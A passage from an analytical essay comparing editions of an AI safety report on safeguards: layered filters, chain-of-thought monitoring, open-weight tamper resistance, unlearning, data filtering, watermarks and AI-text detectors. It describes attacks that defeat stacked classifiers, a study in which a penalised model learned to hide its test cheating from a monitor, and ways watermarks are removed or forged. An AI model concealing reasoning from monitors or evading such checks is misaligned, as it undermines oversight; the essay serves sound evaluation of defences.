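The case for layering rests on multiplication. If *F*<sub>1</sub>, *F*<sub>2</sub> and *F*<sub>3</sub> are the failures of three layers, the chance that an attack gets through all of them is:

$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(F_1)\times P(F_2\mid F_1)\times P(F_3\mid F_1, F_2)$$

The middle term is the chance that layer 2 misses an attack that layer 1 missed, and the last term is the chance that layer 3 misses an attack that layers 1 and 2 both missed.

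Suppose a system has three layers of safeguards, each of which stops 90% of attacks on its own. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through all three (10% × 10% × 10%). If they all fail on the same attacks, anything that passes the first layer also passes the other two, so 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

Real systems are probably in between. The next table assumes that some share of attacks beats every layer and that the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer still stops 90% of attacks overall.

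| Share of attacks that beats every layer | Get through three layers | Get through four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If just one attack in a hundred exploits a shared weakness, three layers let through about eleven times as many attacks as the simple multiplication gives, and a fourth layer of the same kind barely helps. Attackers also don't choose attacks at random, and one who finds an attack that exploits the shared weakness can keep using it.

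Layers can share a weakness. If a company builds its classifiers from similar models and trains them on the same examples, they may all misclassify a request in an unfamiliar style. An attacker can also combine a separate trick for each layer. The attacks that Cunningham and colleagues found scattered the question to get past the input classifier and asked for a disguised answer to get past the output classifier. The Second Key Update warns of the same problem and cites research on attacks designed to break each layer of a system.

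Such attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult multiple-choice science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. An attacker who gets past every filter may therefore receive poor advice. But the gap between the two scores suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and attackers can look for better ones.

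Layers are less likely to fail together if they fail for different reasons. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and classifiers pick up partly different signals, and that a combination can be stronger than either alone. Measures outside the AI system may differ even more, because a prompt that can fool several text classifiers at once has no effect on a laboratory supplier's checks. The 2026 Report mentions controls on the materials for a biological attack and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

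In their definitions, the Interim Report and the 2026 Report both describe the layers as "independent", a condition the multiplication requires. The captions to the Swiss cheese diagrams in the Second Key Update and the 2026 Report say that layering can offer "much stronger protection", but they don't repeat this condition or give any measure of how far real safeguards meet it.

### Feedback on written reasoning

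The Second Key Update warns that if developers give a model feedback based on its chain of thought, the model may learn to hide suspicious reasoning from monitors while still producing the unwanted result. The 2026 Report repeats the warning but also calls chain-of-thought monitors an effective way to spot flaws in how models reason.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A model in training earns one point for each programming task where its code passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 points on average. The model can also take a shortcut by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, which always earns the point. To discourage this, the developer subtracts a penalty whenever the model mentions a shortcut in its chain of thought.

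| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The silent shortcut scores highest whenever there is a penalty, and a larger penalty doesn't change that. It only makes openness more expensive.

An experiment had shown this effect eight months before the update. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training when its chain of thought revealed that it was cheating on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its intent and went on cheating. The Second Key Update cites this study as an example of monitoring but not as evidence for its warning, which is only that feedback "may" lead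 to concealment.

The experiment supports the warning, but it tested a deliberate penalty and does not show how often ordinary training has the same result. A developer who relied on the chain of thought alone would see fewer signs of cheating and might wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

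## Safeguards in models whose weights are public

Filters, monitors and quick updates rely on the developer running the model on its own computers, where every request passes through its systems. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the learned parameters that turn an input into an answer, and run the model elsewhere.

### Why outside protection ends at release

A classifier is a separate program, and people who run a downloaded model can choose not to use it. The developer can't see what they ask, close an abusive account or limit the number of attempts. The developer also can't use Rapid Response, because that method starts with finding a jailbreak in past conversations.

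A company that hosts a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, as the 2026 Report points out, can't guarantee that anyone will switch to it. The developer also can't recall the old version. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but other people keep their copies. The 2025 Report noted that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the leading open models of its time, fits on a USB stick. Publishing a model's weights is therefore irreversible, while a developer that keeps them private can still publish them later.

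Refusal training is part of the weights, so it stays with the model after release. However, it leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and people who have the weights can change them. Companies often train open models further for their own tasks, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary training data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Open models therefore need tamper resistance, or protection inside the weights that survives later changes to them.

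### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or skills. Researchers first proposed it as a way to remove the influence of particular training data for privacy and copyright reasons. In safety research, it might be used to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon.

Some methods edit the model's inner workings directly. Others continue its training with an objective that looks roughly like this:

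$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

- *θ* stands for the model's parameters.
- *L*<sub>keep</sub> grows as the model gets worse at what it should still be able to do.
- *L*<sub>forget</sub> grows as the model gets better at the unwanted subject.
- *λ* sets the balance between the two.

Raising *λ* removes more of the unwanted subject but may damage neighbouring knowledge, such as ordinary medicine. The objective also measures only how the model performs on the training examples, so a model can do badly on them and still hold the knowledge somewhere in its parameters.

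*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets a stricter standard: restoring a capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Weaker suppression can still help in a closed model, because outsiders can't change its weights, but it may help very little in an open one.

Even complete removal of a capability might not last. Barez, Fu and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that models can reconstruct lost capabilities, which limits what unlearning can achieve.

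### A firmer judgment on unlearning

| Edition | How well unlearning works |
|---|---|
| Interim Report | "can help", but "can often fail" to be robust |
| 2025 Report | Often suppresses a capability without fully removing it |
| Second Key Update | Further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it |
| 2026 Report | Can make models "substantially safer", but is "challenging to do robustly" |

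The assessment of unlearning became more negative between May 2024 and November 2025, as the evidence that methods fall short of an unchanged standard became more specific. The Interim Report says that ideal unlearning would keep a model from showing the unwanted behaviour when someone tries to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, or after a small amount of further training. The 2025 Report explains why methods fall short of this, and in a passage on copyright it also expresses doubt that unlearning will be practical in the long run. The Second Key Update quantifies the condition on further training and cites six works for it.

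The 2026 Report leaves out the number and mentions a benefit first. The team and the evidence had barely changed, so the difference is probably in presentation. Later research supports the firmer wording. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested existing methods on public models and found none that removed a capability both selectively and durably.

### Filtering what the model learns from

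Developers can instead remove dangerous documents from the text used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. An attacker then has to train the model on the dangerous subject rather than uncover knowledge it already contains.

A perfect filter would meet Google DeepMind's standard, because restoring the capability would be the same task as creating it. That task could still be easy, since a model that knows a lot of general biology may learn the missing part quickly.

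Filtering is also hard to do well. According to the 2026 Report, the size of the datasets makes filtering expensive, filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful can depend on the context. Some dangerous abilities are too useful to remove. The Second Key Update gives the example of programming, which is valuable for legitimate work but also helps people carry out cyberattacks.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

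*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for filtering. It compares several models trained from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Other open studies at the time used models with fewer than two billion parameters.

Their filter first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The filter then used a classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to assess the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

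The researchers tested two versions of the filter. The strict version removed every document that the word search caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The milder version filtered the main training set the same way but used the classifier in a shorter final phase, which kept more harmless science.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology related to biological threats. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

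On the harder version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, with no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this, while existing methods applied after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Further training on harmless text also did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly made circuit breakers ineffective. This matters for companies that adapt a model without intending to weaken its safeguards.

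#### What filtering did not prevent

Filtering removes knowledge from the model, but the model can still use knowledge that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breakers made them worse at using such passages, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood every attack in the study. The researchers add that a model offers limited extra help to someone who can already find the right document.

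Filtering also seems to keep facts out of a model but not to prevent harmful tendencies. Other researchers had removed offensive and otherwise harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A model can be rude or try to comply with a harmful request without any such knowledge. The study did not test this hypothesis directly.

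The experiment also has limits. The models were small, handled only text, had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions don't show whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The researchers call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" of training. They expect good training material to be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how much material an attacker would need for a truly dangerous subject.

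### How much the reports rest on one study

The series rates filtering more favourably than unlearning. The Second Key Update states that filtering can "more robustly prevent misuse of open-weight models". The 2026 Report calls filtering an effective mitigation for some capabilities, and adds that it can prevent harmful retraining "10 times more effectively" than defences added later.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining, which does not mean that a tenth as many attackers would succeed. Someone with the material and patience to keep retraining might still succeed, and one success may be enough because nobody can recall the model.

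The 2026 Report cites this same study each time it links filtering to tamper resistance. Stephen Casper, who led the study with Kyle O'Brien, helped write the 2025 Report and both later publications on safeguards. Several of its other researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which houses the series' secretariat. These ties do not make the result wrong, and the team released its models and code so others could check it. But the favourable judgment would be stronger if it drew on work by several independent groups using larger models.

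Work from 2026 is mostly consistent with this. Tse and colleagues, who work at the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reviewed recent studies and concluded that filtering appears to be among the most durable defences available. They also note that researchers still don't know which training content produces which capabilities. Their framework includes no new experiments, and Z.AI has a commercial interest in releasing open models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, still lists better tamper resistance as a research goal.

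### From "immature" to an evidence gap

The Second Key Update concludes that technical mitigations for open-weight models "remain immature". The 2026 Report more mildly describes a "key evidence gap" about how well these techniques work in the real world. It also reports that major developers have begun to use them, citing gpt-oss, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI deliberately retrained the models for harmful purposes before release and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

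This test is useful because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. But the developer ran it on its own product, and a result below the threshold may only mean that the model was not very capable; a stronger model would test the same safeguards harder. The change of wording therefore softens the judgment a little, but the main uncertainty remains.

### A lag of months

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how capable open models are. The Second Key Update put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. The 2026 Report repeats this in its text, but the caption to its chart gives a lag of "approximately one year". The chart uses the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI used that index to estimate an average lag of three months, so "less than a year" was correct but gave readers little idea of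 how small the gap might be.

Newer estimates also fall well below a year, but they don't clearly show that the lag has shrunk since the Second Key Update. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index for January to May 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap in cybersecurity, which was between six and ten months through most of 2025, had narrowed to between four and seven. Estimates also depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

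A short lag between closed and open models limits what the safeguards on closed models can achieve. Anthropic added precautions to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An open model of similar general ability would have appeared in September 2025 if the lag were four months, or around May 2026 if it were a year. Both dates have passed. Such a model would not necessarily contain as much information about weapons, especially if its developer filtered the training data, but filters like those around Claude can't make up for weapons information that the developer missed.

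The largest open models also need expensive hardware and expertise, which keeps many people from modifying them. But Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled group can remove the safeguards once and share the result with everyone else.

Some developers respond by delaying the release of the weights. Z.AI first let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A delay gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't make the published model less capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Filtering would be difficult here because the same skill with code makes the model useful.

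## Watermarks and provenance records

Some safeguards deal with content after a model has made it. A watermark or a signed provenance record can help an editor, a platform or an investigator find out where a fake photograph or a propaganda article came from, but it doesn't stop a model from producing one.

Since 2024 the series has described such marks as useful but removable. That judgment is easier to check by asking separately whether software can detect an untouched mark, whether the mark survives deliberate attempts to remove it, and whether companies apply it at all.

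### How a green-list watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time by scoring every token in its vocabulary and drawing one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed watermarking text by biasing this draw. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), the scheme uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed amount, *δ*, to the score of every green token. The text reads normally but contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

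If the green tokens had a combined probability *q* before the change, their new probability is:

$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{\delta}}{q\,e^{\delta} + (1-q)}$$

If *δ* is 0.62, a 50% chance of picking a green token rises to 65%, but a 1% chance rises only to 1.8%. The watermark therefore needs places where several tokens are plausible, and computer code and short factual answers have few of them.

To check a passage, a detector with the same key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If the two lists are equally long, a passage of *T* tokens with *G* green ones gets the score:

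$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

The score measures how far the count of green tokens is from the number expected by chance. An unmarked passage of 200 words, counting each word as one token, should have about 100 green tokens. If 130 are green, *z* is about 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high.

Suppose someone rewrites the passage and disrupts the watermark in two-thirds of its words. The remaining third is still 65% green, but the rest falls back to 50%, leaving about 110 green words and a *z* of 1.4. Roughly one unmarked passage in eleven scores at least that high, so the score can't establish that the passage was watermarked. A common threshold is 4, which wrongly flags about 30 unmarked passages in a million. A lenient threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 10,000 in a million and would still miss the rewritten passage.

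Length matters as much as the share of green words:

| Length in words | *z* at 65% green | *z* at 55% green |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 800 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

The same rewriting that hides the watermark in a 200-word passage fails to hide it in a 2,000-word essay. Mixing in human writing also weakens the signal. If someone puts the original 200 watermarked words into an article with 600 words of their own, the score for the whole article is only 2.1. Nemecek and colleagues point out that whether a watermark counts as removed depends on the length of the passage and the detector's threshold.

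### SynthID-Text

The green-list scheme slightly changes which words a model tends to use. Google's SynthID-Text, used in its Gemini products since 2024, can avoid this by changing only how the software makes the random draw that picks each word.

In a simplified version, the software draws two candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities. The key gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, as if by coin toss, and the higher number wins. When the candidates differ, 75% of winners have a 1, compared with 50% of tokens in unmarked text. When both draws produce the same token, the contest has no effect. The real system runs a tournament with several rounds, and the detector averages the numbers over the whole passage.

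Across all possible keys, each candidate word is as likely as its rival to get the higher number, so a single response follows the same probabilities as it would without the watermark. Repeated responses to the same prompt become more alike if the key stays the same. Google's method also has a stronger setting that changes the probabilities to make the watermark easier to detect.

### Images, recordings and signed records

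An image has far more room for a mark than a paragraph does. Suppose a developer makes each of a million pixels one brightness level lighter or darker, following a secret pattern. Nobody would notice a change of one level in 256. A detector that knows the pattern can add up how well each pixel matches it. If brightness normally varies by about 50 levels across the picture, the mark gives a *z* of around 20. Audio watermarks hide a similar pattern in the sound wave. Compression, cropping and other editing can weaken the pattern or shift it out of place.

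A signed provenance record describes a file's origin. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The camera or program that makes the file computes a short code, called a hash, from its contents, then signs the hash and that description with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has since changed even one pixel, the hash no longer matches the file.

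A signed provenance record is hard to forge without the private key, but it is easily lost because it is separate from the content itself. A screenshot, for example, copies the picture without the record. A watermark stays in the picture when someone copies it, but it is weaker proof of who put it there. A valid signature also proves only who signed the file, so a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

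### What the editions concluded

| Edition | Detecting an untouched mark | Surviving an attacker | Use by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | "easy for an algorithm to detect" | "Moderately sophisticated actors" can usually get around it | — |
| 2025 Report | "near perfect accuracy" | The same, and "simple modifications" can remove it | Monitoring methods in general face "few technical barriers" |
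| Second Key Update | Techniques have improved | Defences "currently lag behind adaptive attacks" | "implementation remains inconsistent" |
| 2026 Report | Marks make detection "easier" | Marks "can often be removed or altered" | Adoption of safeguards in general "can vary across developers" |

The summary of the Interim Report calls watermarking useful but says that moderately sophisticated actors can usually circumvent it. The 2025 Report repeats this sentence almost word for word. The writers had probably looked at the question again, because the matching passage in the body cites four works on removing watermarks, up from two in the Interim Report.

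The 2025 Report gives inconsistent accounts of how hard watermarks are to remove. Different parts attribute removal to "moderately skilled actors", "moderate effort", "sophisticated adversaries" and "simple modifications to data". A school that wants to know whether a pupil could remove a watermark would get a different answer from each phrase, and the report gives no measurement to decide between them.

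The Second Key Update reports progress on watermarks and on standard file formats that record how content was made. One method it cites can verify an image's origin even after compression and some kinds of editing. Another spreads a text watermark over several groups of words while keeping the writing fluent. But the update states that attackers can remove, forge or degrade these signals through "relatively simple post-processing", citing three works.

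The update is firmer on this than the earlier summaries, but the 2025 Report had already mentioned simple modifications and ways to trick watermark detectors. The update moved both points from the body into the key information, where more people will read them.

Bengio and colleagues softened the wording again in the 2026 Report. They call watermarks "promising" for verifying content and say that "skilled actors" can remove them if developers use them alone. They also say new research shows how combining marks, standards and policies can make up for the weaknesses of each, but the only source they cite for this comes from industry. They do not explain why they now say removal takes skill, when ten weeks earlier they said it took relatively simple processing.

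The reports' assessment of signed records has changed in a different way. The Interim Report said it was unclear whether tampering could defeat marks that a camera adds to genuine pictures. The 2025 Report judged such methods "very hard to tamper with at the device level" and encrypted signatures very hard to counterfeit. The 2026 Report groups watermarks and metadata together in its summary table and says that people can forge or remove both. That is true of ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit, but it obscures the main advantage of a signature, which is that it is hard to forge.

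#### The fingerprint comparison

The Interim Report and the 2025 Report use the same sentence to defend watermarks, comparing them to fingerprints, which are easy to avoid or remove but still very useful in forensic science. The 2026 Report keeps the comparison and extends it to metadata.

Like fingerprints, watermarks can be useful evidence even if a careful criminal would not leave them. Many people who spread AI-generated content are careless or have no reason to hide where it came from. In other ways, the comparison overstates the value of watermarks. People leave fingerprints on whatever they touch unless they take precautions, while AI content has a watermark only if the developer added one. Most watermarks also identify a model with perhaps millions of users, rather than a person as a fingerprint does. And planting someone else's fingerprint takes some effort, while software can copy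 a watermark.

### Detecting an untouched mark

In the largest test of a text watermark, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared users' feedback on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. They reported in 2024 that they had found no difference.

The trial shows that Google could run the method at a very large scale without annoying users. However, Nemecek and colleagues note that Google ran the trial itself, published only overall results, and used the setting that preserves the model's probabilities, which keeps quality equal by design. The trial also did not measure how often a detector would recognise the marked text.

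Nemecek and colleagues tested both on two open models with eight and nine billion parameters, using Google's published code. They generated answers to 500 general questions with and without the watermark, plus a second unmarked set from a different random starting point. The watermark changed a standard measure of fluency by 0.3%, no more than the difference between the two unmarked sets. On 364 programming problems, the share of correct programs fell from 63.8% to 60.7% for one model and did not measurably change for the other.

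Detection was less impressive. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked text, the detector recognised 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. It did little better than guessing on code. More than a quarter of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, because the model had so few options when generating them.

Nobody had tampered with these passages, so the 2025 Report's claim that watermarks allow "near perfect accuracy" without tampering is too broad for text. It may hold for long passages with a strong mark, and it is more plausible for images. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple detector that averages the numbers, and the trained detector in Google's code might do better. Still, the Report should have qualified its claim by length and type of content. Neither of the two later publications on safeguards repeats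 the claim.

A watermark can also appear in text that a person wrote. Anthropic acknowledges that its text watermark shows that its model, Claude, was involved but does not establish authorship. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reports that even text Claude has only proofread carries the mark, although EU law exempts such text from marking. An employer who treated the mark as proof that AI wrote a text could wrongly accuse someone who only asked Claude to check spelling.

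### Removal and forgery

In the studies that Nemecek and colleagues review, text watermarks generally survived light editing and mixing with human text, as long as enough marked words remained. Rewording by a second model weakened them substantially, and they did not survive translation.

"Moderately sophisticated actors" and the 2026 Report's "skilled actors" both overstate the skill needed to remove a text watermark, since almost anyone with access to a chatbot can have a text reworded. For text, the Second Key Update's phrase about simple processing fits the evidence best. Image watermarks vary more in durability. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a 2023 workshop, noted that ordinary JPEG compression could remove some of them, but newer designs aim to withstand it.

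A theoretical result limits how well any watermark that preserves quality can resist removal. If an attacker can make small changes to a text and tell whether each version is still as good as the original, then after enough changes the text will be close to a random pick from all the good answers to the same request. A detector that still flagged it would also flag many good answers that people had written themselves. Removal may still take a lot of effort, and an attacker might find it easier to use a model that adds no watermark.

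People who run an open-weight model themselves can easily leave out the step that adds the text watermark. Developers can instead put an identifying pattern into the weights to help investigators work out which model somebody has used or modified. According to the 2026 Report, making such patterns survive changes to the model is still an open problem.

People can also forge watermarks, adding them to genuine content to make it look fake. A politician could use a forged watermark to dismiss a real recording. The 2023 workshop proceedings had already warned about this, but the Interim Report's 2024 passage on watermarks mentions only removal, which makes fake content look genuine.

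The risk of forgery makes it harder to decide who should have a detector. In the green-list scheme, the same key is used to detect and create the mark, so a company that published its key would help forgers. The company could instead keep the key secret and check texts on request, but then everyone would depend on its verdict, and attackers could use the service to test their attempts. Nemecek and colleagues describe newer schemes with separate keys, in which anyone can check a mark but only the developer can make one.

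### Whether companies mark their content

For several years, marking AI-generated content was mostly voluntary. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. It argued that people could get around the watermark, that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at its scale, and that detection might disproportionately affect non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. Google released a text watermark in 2024.

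The Second Key Update's section on company policies cites a study of how well AI companies had kept their voluntary promises. The companies did best on provenance measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models' weights. This is compatible with the update's remark that implementation is inconsistent, because companies may have kept their provenance promises poorly even though they kept their other promises less well.

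Audits from 2025 support the remark about inconsistency. Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. Later that year, the publication Indicator posted hundreds of AI-generated images and videos on large social platforms, and most appeared without a label. A missing label could mean the platform stripped the mark, ignored it or never received one.

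On 2 August 2026, after the 2026 Report came out, Article 50 of the EU AI Act began requiring providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make sure it can be detected as AI-generated. By that date, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code on how to do this.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the output of every new model it launches in the EU. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the policy applies worldwide, and that text gets a watermark based on SynthID-Text while media files get signed metadata. Google and OpenAI put SynthID marks on the images their models generate, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026).

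Marking is therefore much more common than when the series last assessed it, at least among large companies. Some users disliked the change. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool advertised as removing the watermark had more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

It is hard to tell how well the marking works. Nemecek and colleagues found that outsiders could not inspect the settings of Anthropic's or Google's text watermark, and that no company had published its detector's error rates at the scale of real use. A company might switch the watermark off for predictable text such as code, where it is hard to detect anyway, without outsiders knowing.

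Privacy raises a similar problem. The 2025 Report warned that watermarks could help someone track users. The published SynthID-Text method stores nothing about the user, and Anthropic says its mark can't identify anyone. But a company that gave each customer a separate key could identify who generated a text by checking which key matched its watermark. Only an audit of the keys could rule this out, and no institution exists yet to do one.

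Each company uses its own watermarking scheme and keys, and the companies share no detector, so checking a text for many companies' marks requires many separate tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. If an editor runs a human-written article through 20 detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags the article is about 18%.

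Even a perfect mark would help only where the harm depends on deception. Both full reports note that sexual images made without a person's consent can hurt that person even when everyone knows the images are fake. Where deception does matter, people can infer little from a missing mark, because the content could come from a person, a model that adds no mark, or a model whose mark was lost when someone reworded the output.

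## Detectors for unmarked AI-generated content

When content has no watermark or signed record, people who doubt its origin, such as a teacher reading an essay or an editor checking a photograph, can examine only the content itself. AI-content detectors are programs that use statistical patterns in the content to estimate whether AI made it.

The series has called these detectors unreliable since 2024, but that description is now too simple for text detectors. The best commercial ones rarely mistake writing from before chatbots existed for AI text, but how much AI text they catch depends heavily on which model generated it and whether anyone has disguised it.

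### How detectors work

Most commercial detectors are classifiers. A developer collects texts written by people and by language models, then trains a separate model to tell them apart. If all the human examples were news articles and all the AI examples were chatbot answers, the classifier might learn only to recognise news. Pangram, which sells a text detector, therefore pairs human texts with AI texts that closely match them, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026).

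The other approach tests how likely a language model was to produce the passage. The simplest version runs the text through a model and averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens. Language models tend to choose words to which such models assign high probability, so a high score suggests that the text is AI-generated. For example, suppose the model typically assigns a probability of 20% to each token of a chatbot's essay and 5% to each token of a student's. The essays score about −1.6 and −3.0, and a threshold of −2.3 separates them. But if the model has memorised a famous speech and assigns 90% to each of its tokens, the speech scores about −0.1 and looks more AI-generated than the chatbot's essay.

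Newer versions are designed to correct for text that any model could easily predict. Binoculars, a free detector, uses two language models and compares how well one model predicts the text with how well it predicts the other model's predictions.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is human content that a detector labels as AI-made, and a false negative is AI content that it labels as human. The false positive rate is the share of human content that the detector flags.

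As with mistaken refusals, even a low error rate can produce many false accusations when most people are honest. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, 100 of the essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 90 of those.

| False positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Honest writers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |

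The share of flags that are correct also falls when cheating is rarer. If only ten of about 1,000 essays were AI-written and the detector caught nine, a false positive rate of 1% would flag about ten honest writers, so more than half the flags would be wrong.

Pangram used this argument against a competitor, Originality.ai. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reports a false positive rate of 9.24% for Originality.ai's detector. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag about 83 of the 900 written by people.

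The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of texts a person submits. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false positive rates for single essays but higher ones for applicants, who submit several. If errors are independent and each essay has a 1% false positive rate, an honest applicant who submits four essays has almost a 4% chance of at least one false flag. The false positive rate depends, too, on how an institution reads a detector's labels. GPTZero, another commercial detector, can label a text "mixed", and its false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted that label and low-confidence verdicts as signs of AI.

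### What the editions concluded

| Edition | How well detectors work | Weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | "Some unreliable techniques exist" | False positives on familiar text and images |
| 2025 Report | "Unreliable but still useful" | The same, and uneven performance across languages |
| Second Key Update | Researchers "have continued to develop" them | "vulnerable to deliberate tampering" |
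| 2026 Report | "a limited success rate" | Performance varies between media, and tests are out of date |

In the Interim Report, Bengio attributed the false positives to models memorising parts of their training data. As a result, a detector may mistake a common snippet of text or a picture of a famous object for AI output. This is the problem with the famous speech above. It mainly affects likelihood tests, because a classifier can learn that a well-known text is human if its training data include it. The Interim Report also said detection might get harder as AI content became more realistic.

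The 2025 Report repeats both points under a more favourable heading, and Bengio adds that the various tools together can be "immensely helpful for digital forensics". The key information box is more favourable still. It states that current tools "can detect AI-generated content" and omits the word "unreliable", although it warns that moderately skilled users can often get around monitoring tools in general. A policymaker who read only the box would not learn that detectors make mistakes on undisguised content.

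The Second Key Update lists detectors as one of three areas of progress since January 2025, but the four works it cites are weak support for this. One argues that companies should have to provide a detector before they release a model, and another is a survey. The third introduced the detector Binoculars in 2024. Only the fourth dates from 2025, and in its tests, detectors of fake images did badly.

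The 2026 Report is again more critical of detectors, after a softer judgment in January 2025. It says detection tools cannot "keep pace with generation quality" and that detection techniques "have improved but remain inconsistent". Its chapter on societal resilience calls detection algorithms "nascent". None of the main passages on detectors gives a false positive rate, the figure schools would most need.

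### False accusations by text detectors

Early tests supported the word "unreliable". In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the rate fell to about 12%. The detectors' use of likelihood tests explains this well, since people writing in a second language tend to use common words, which are easy for a language model to predict.

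Recent commercial detectors do much better on human writing, at least in English:

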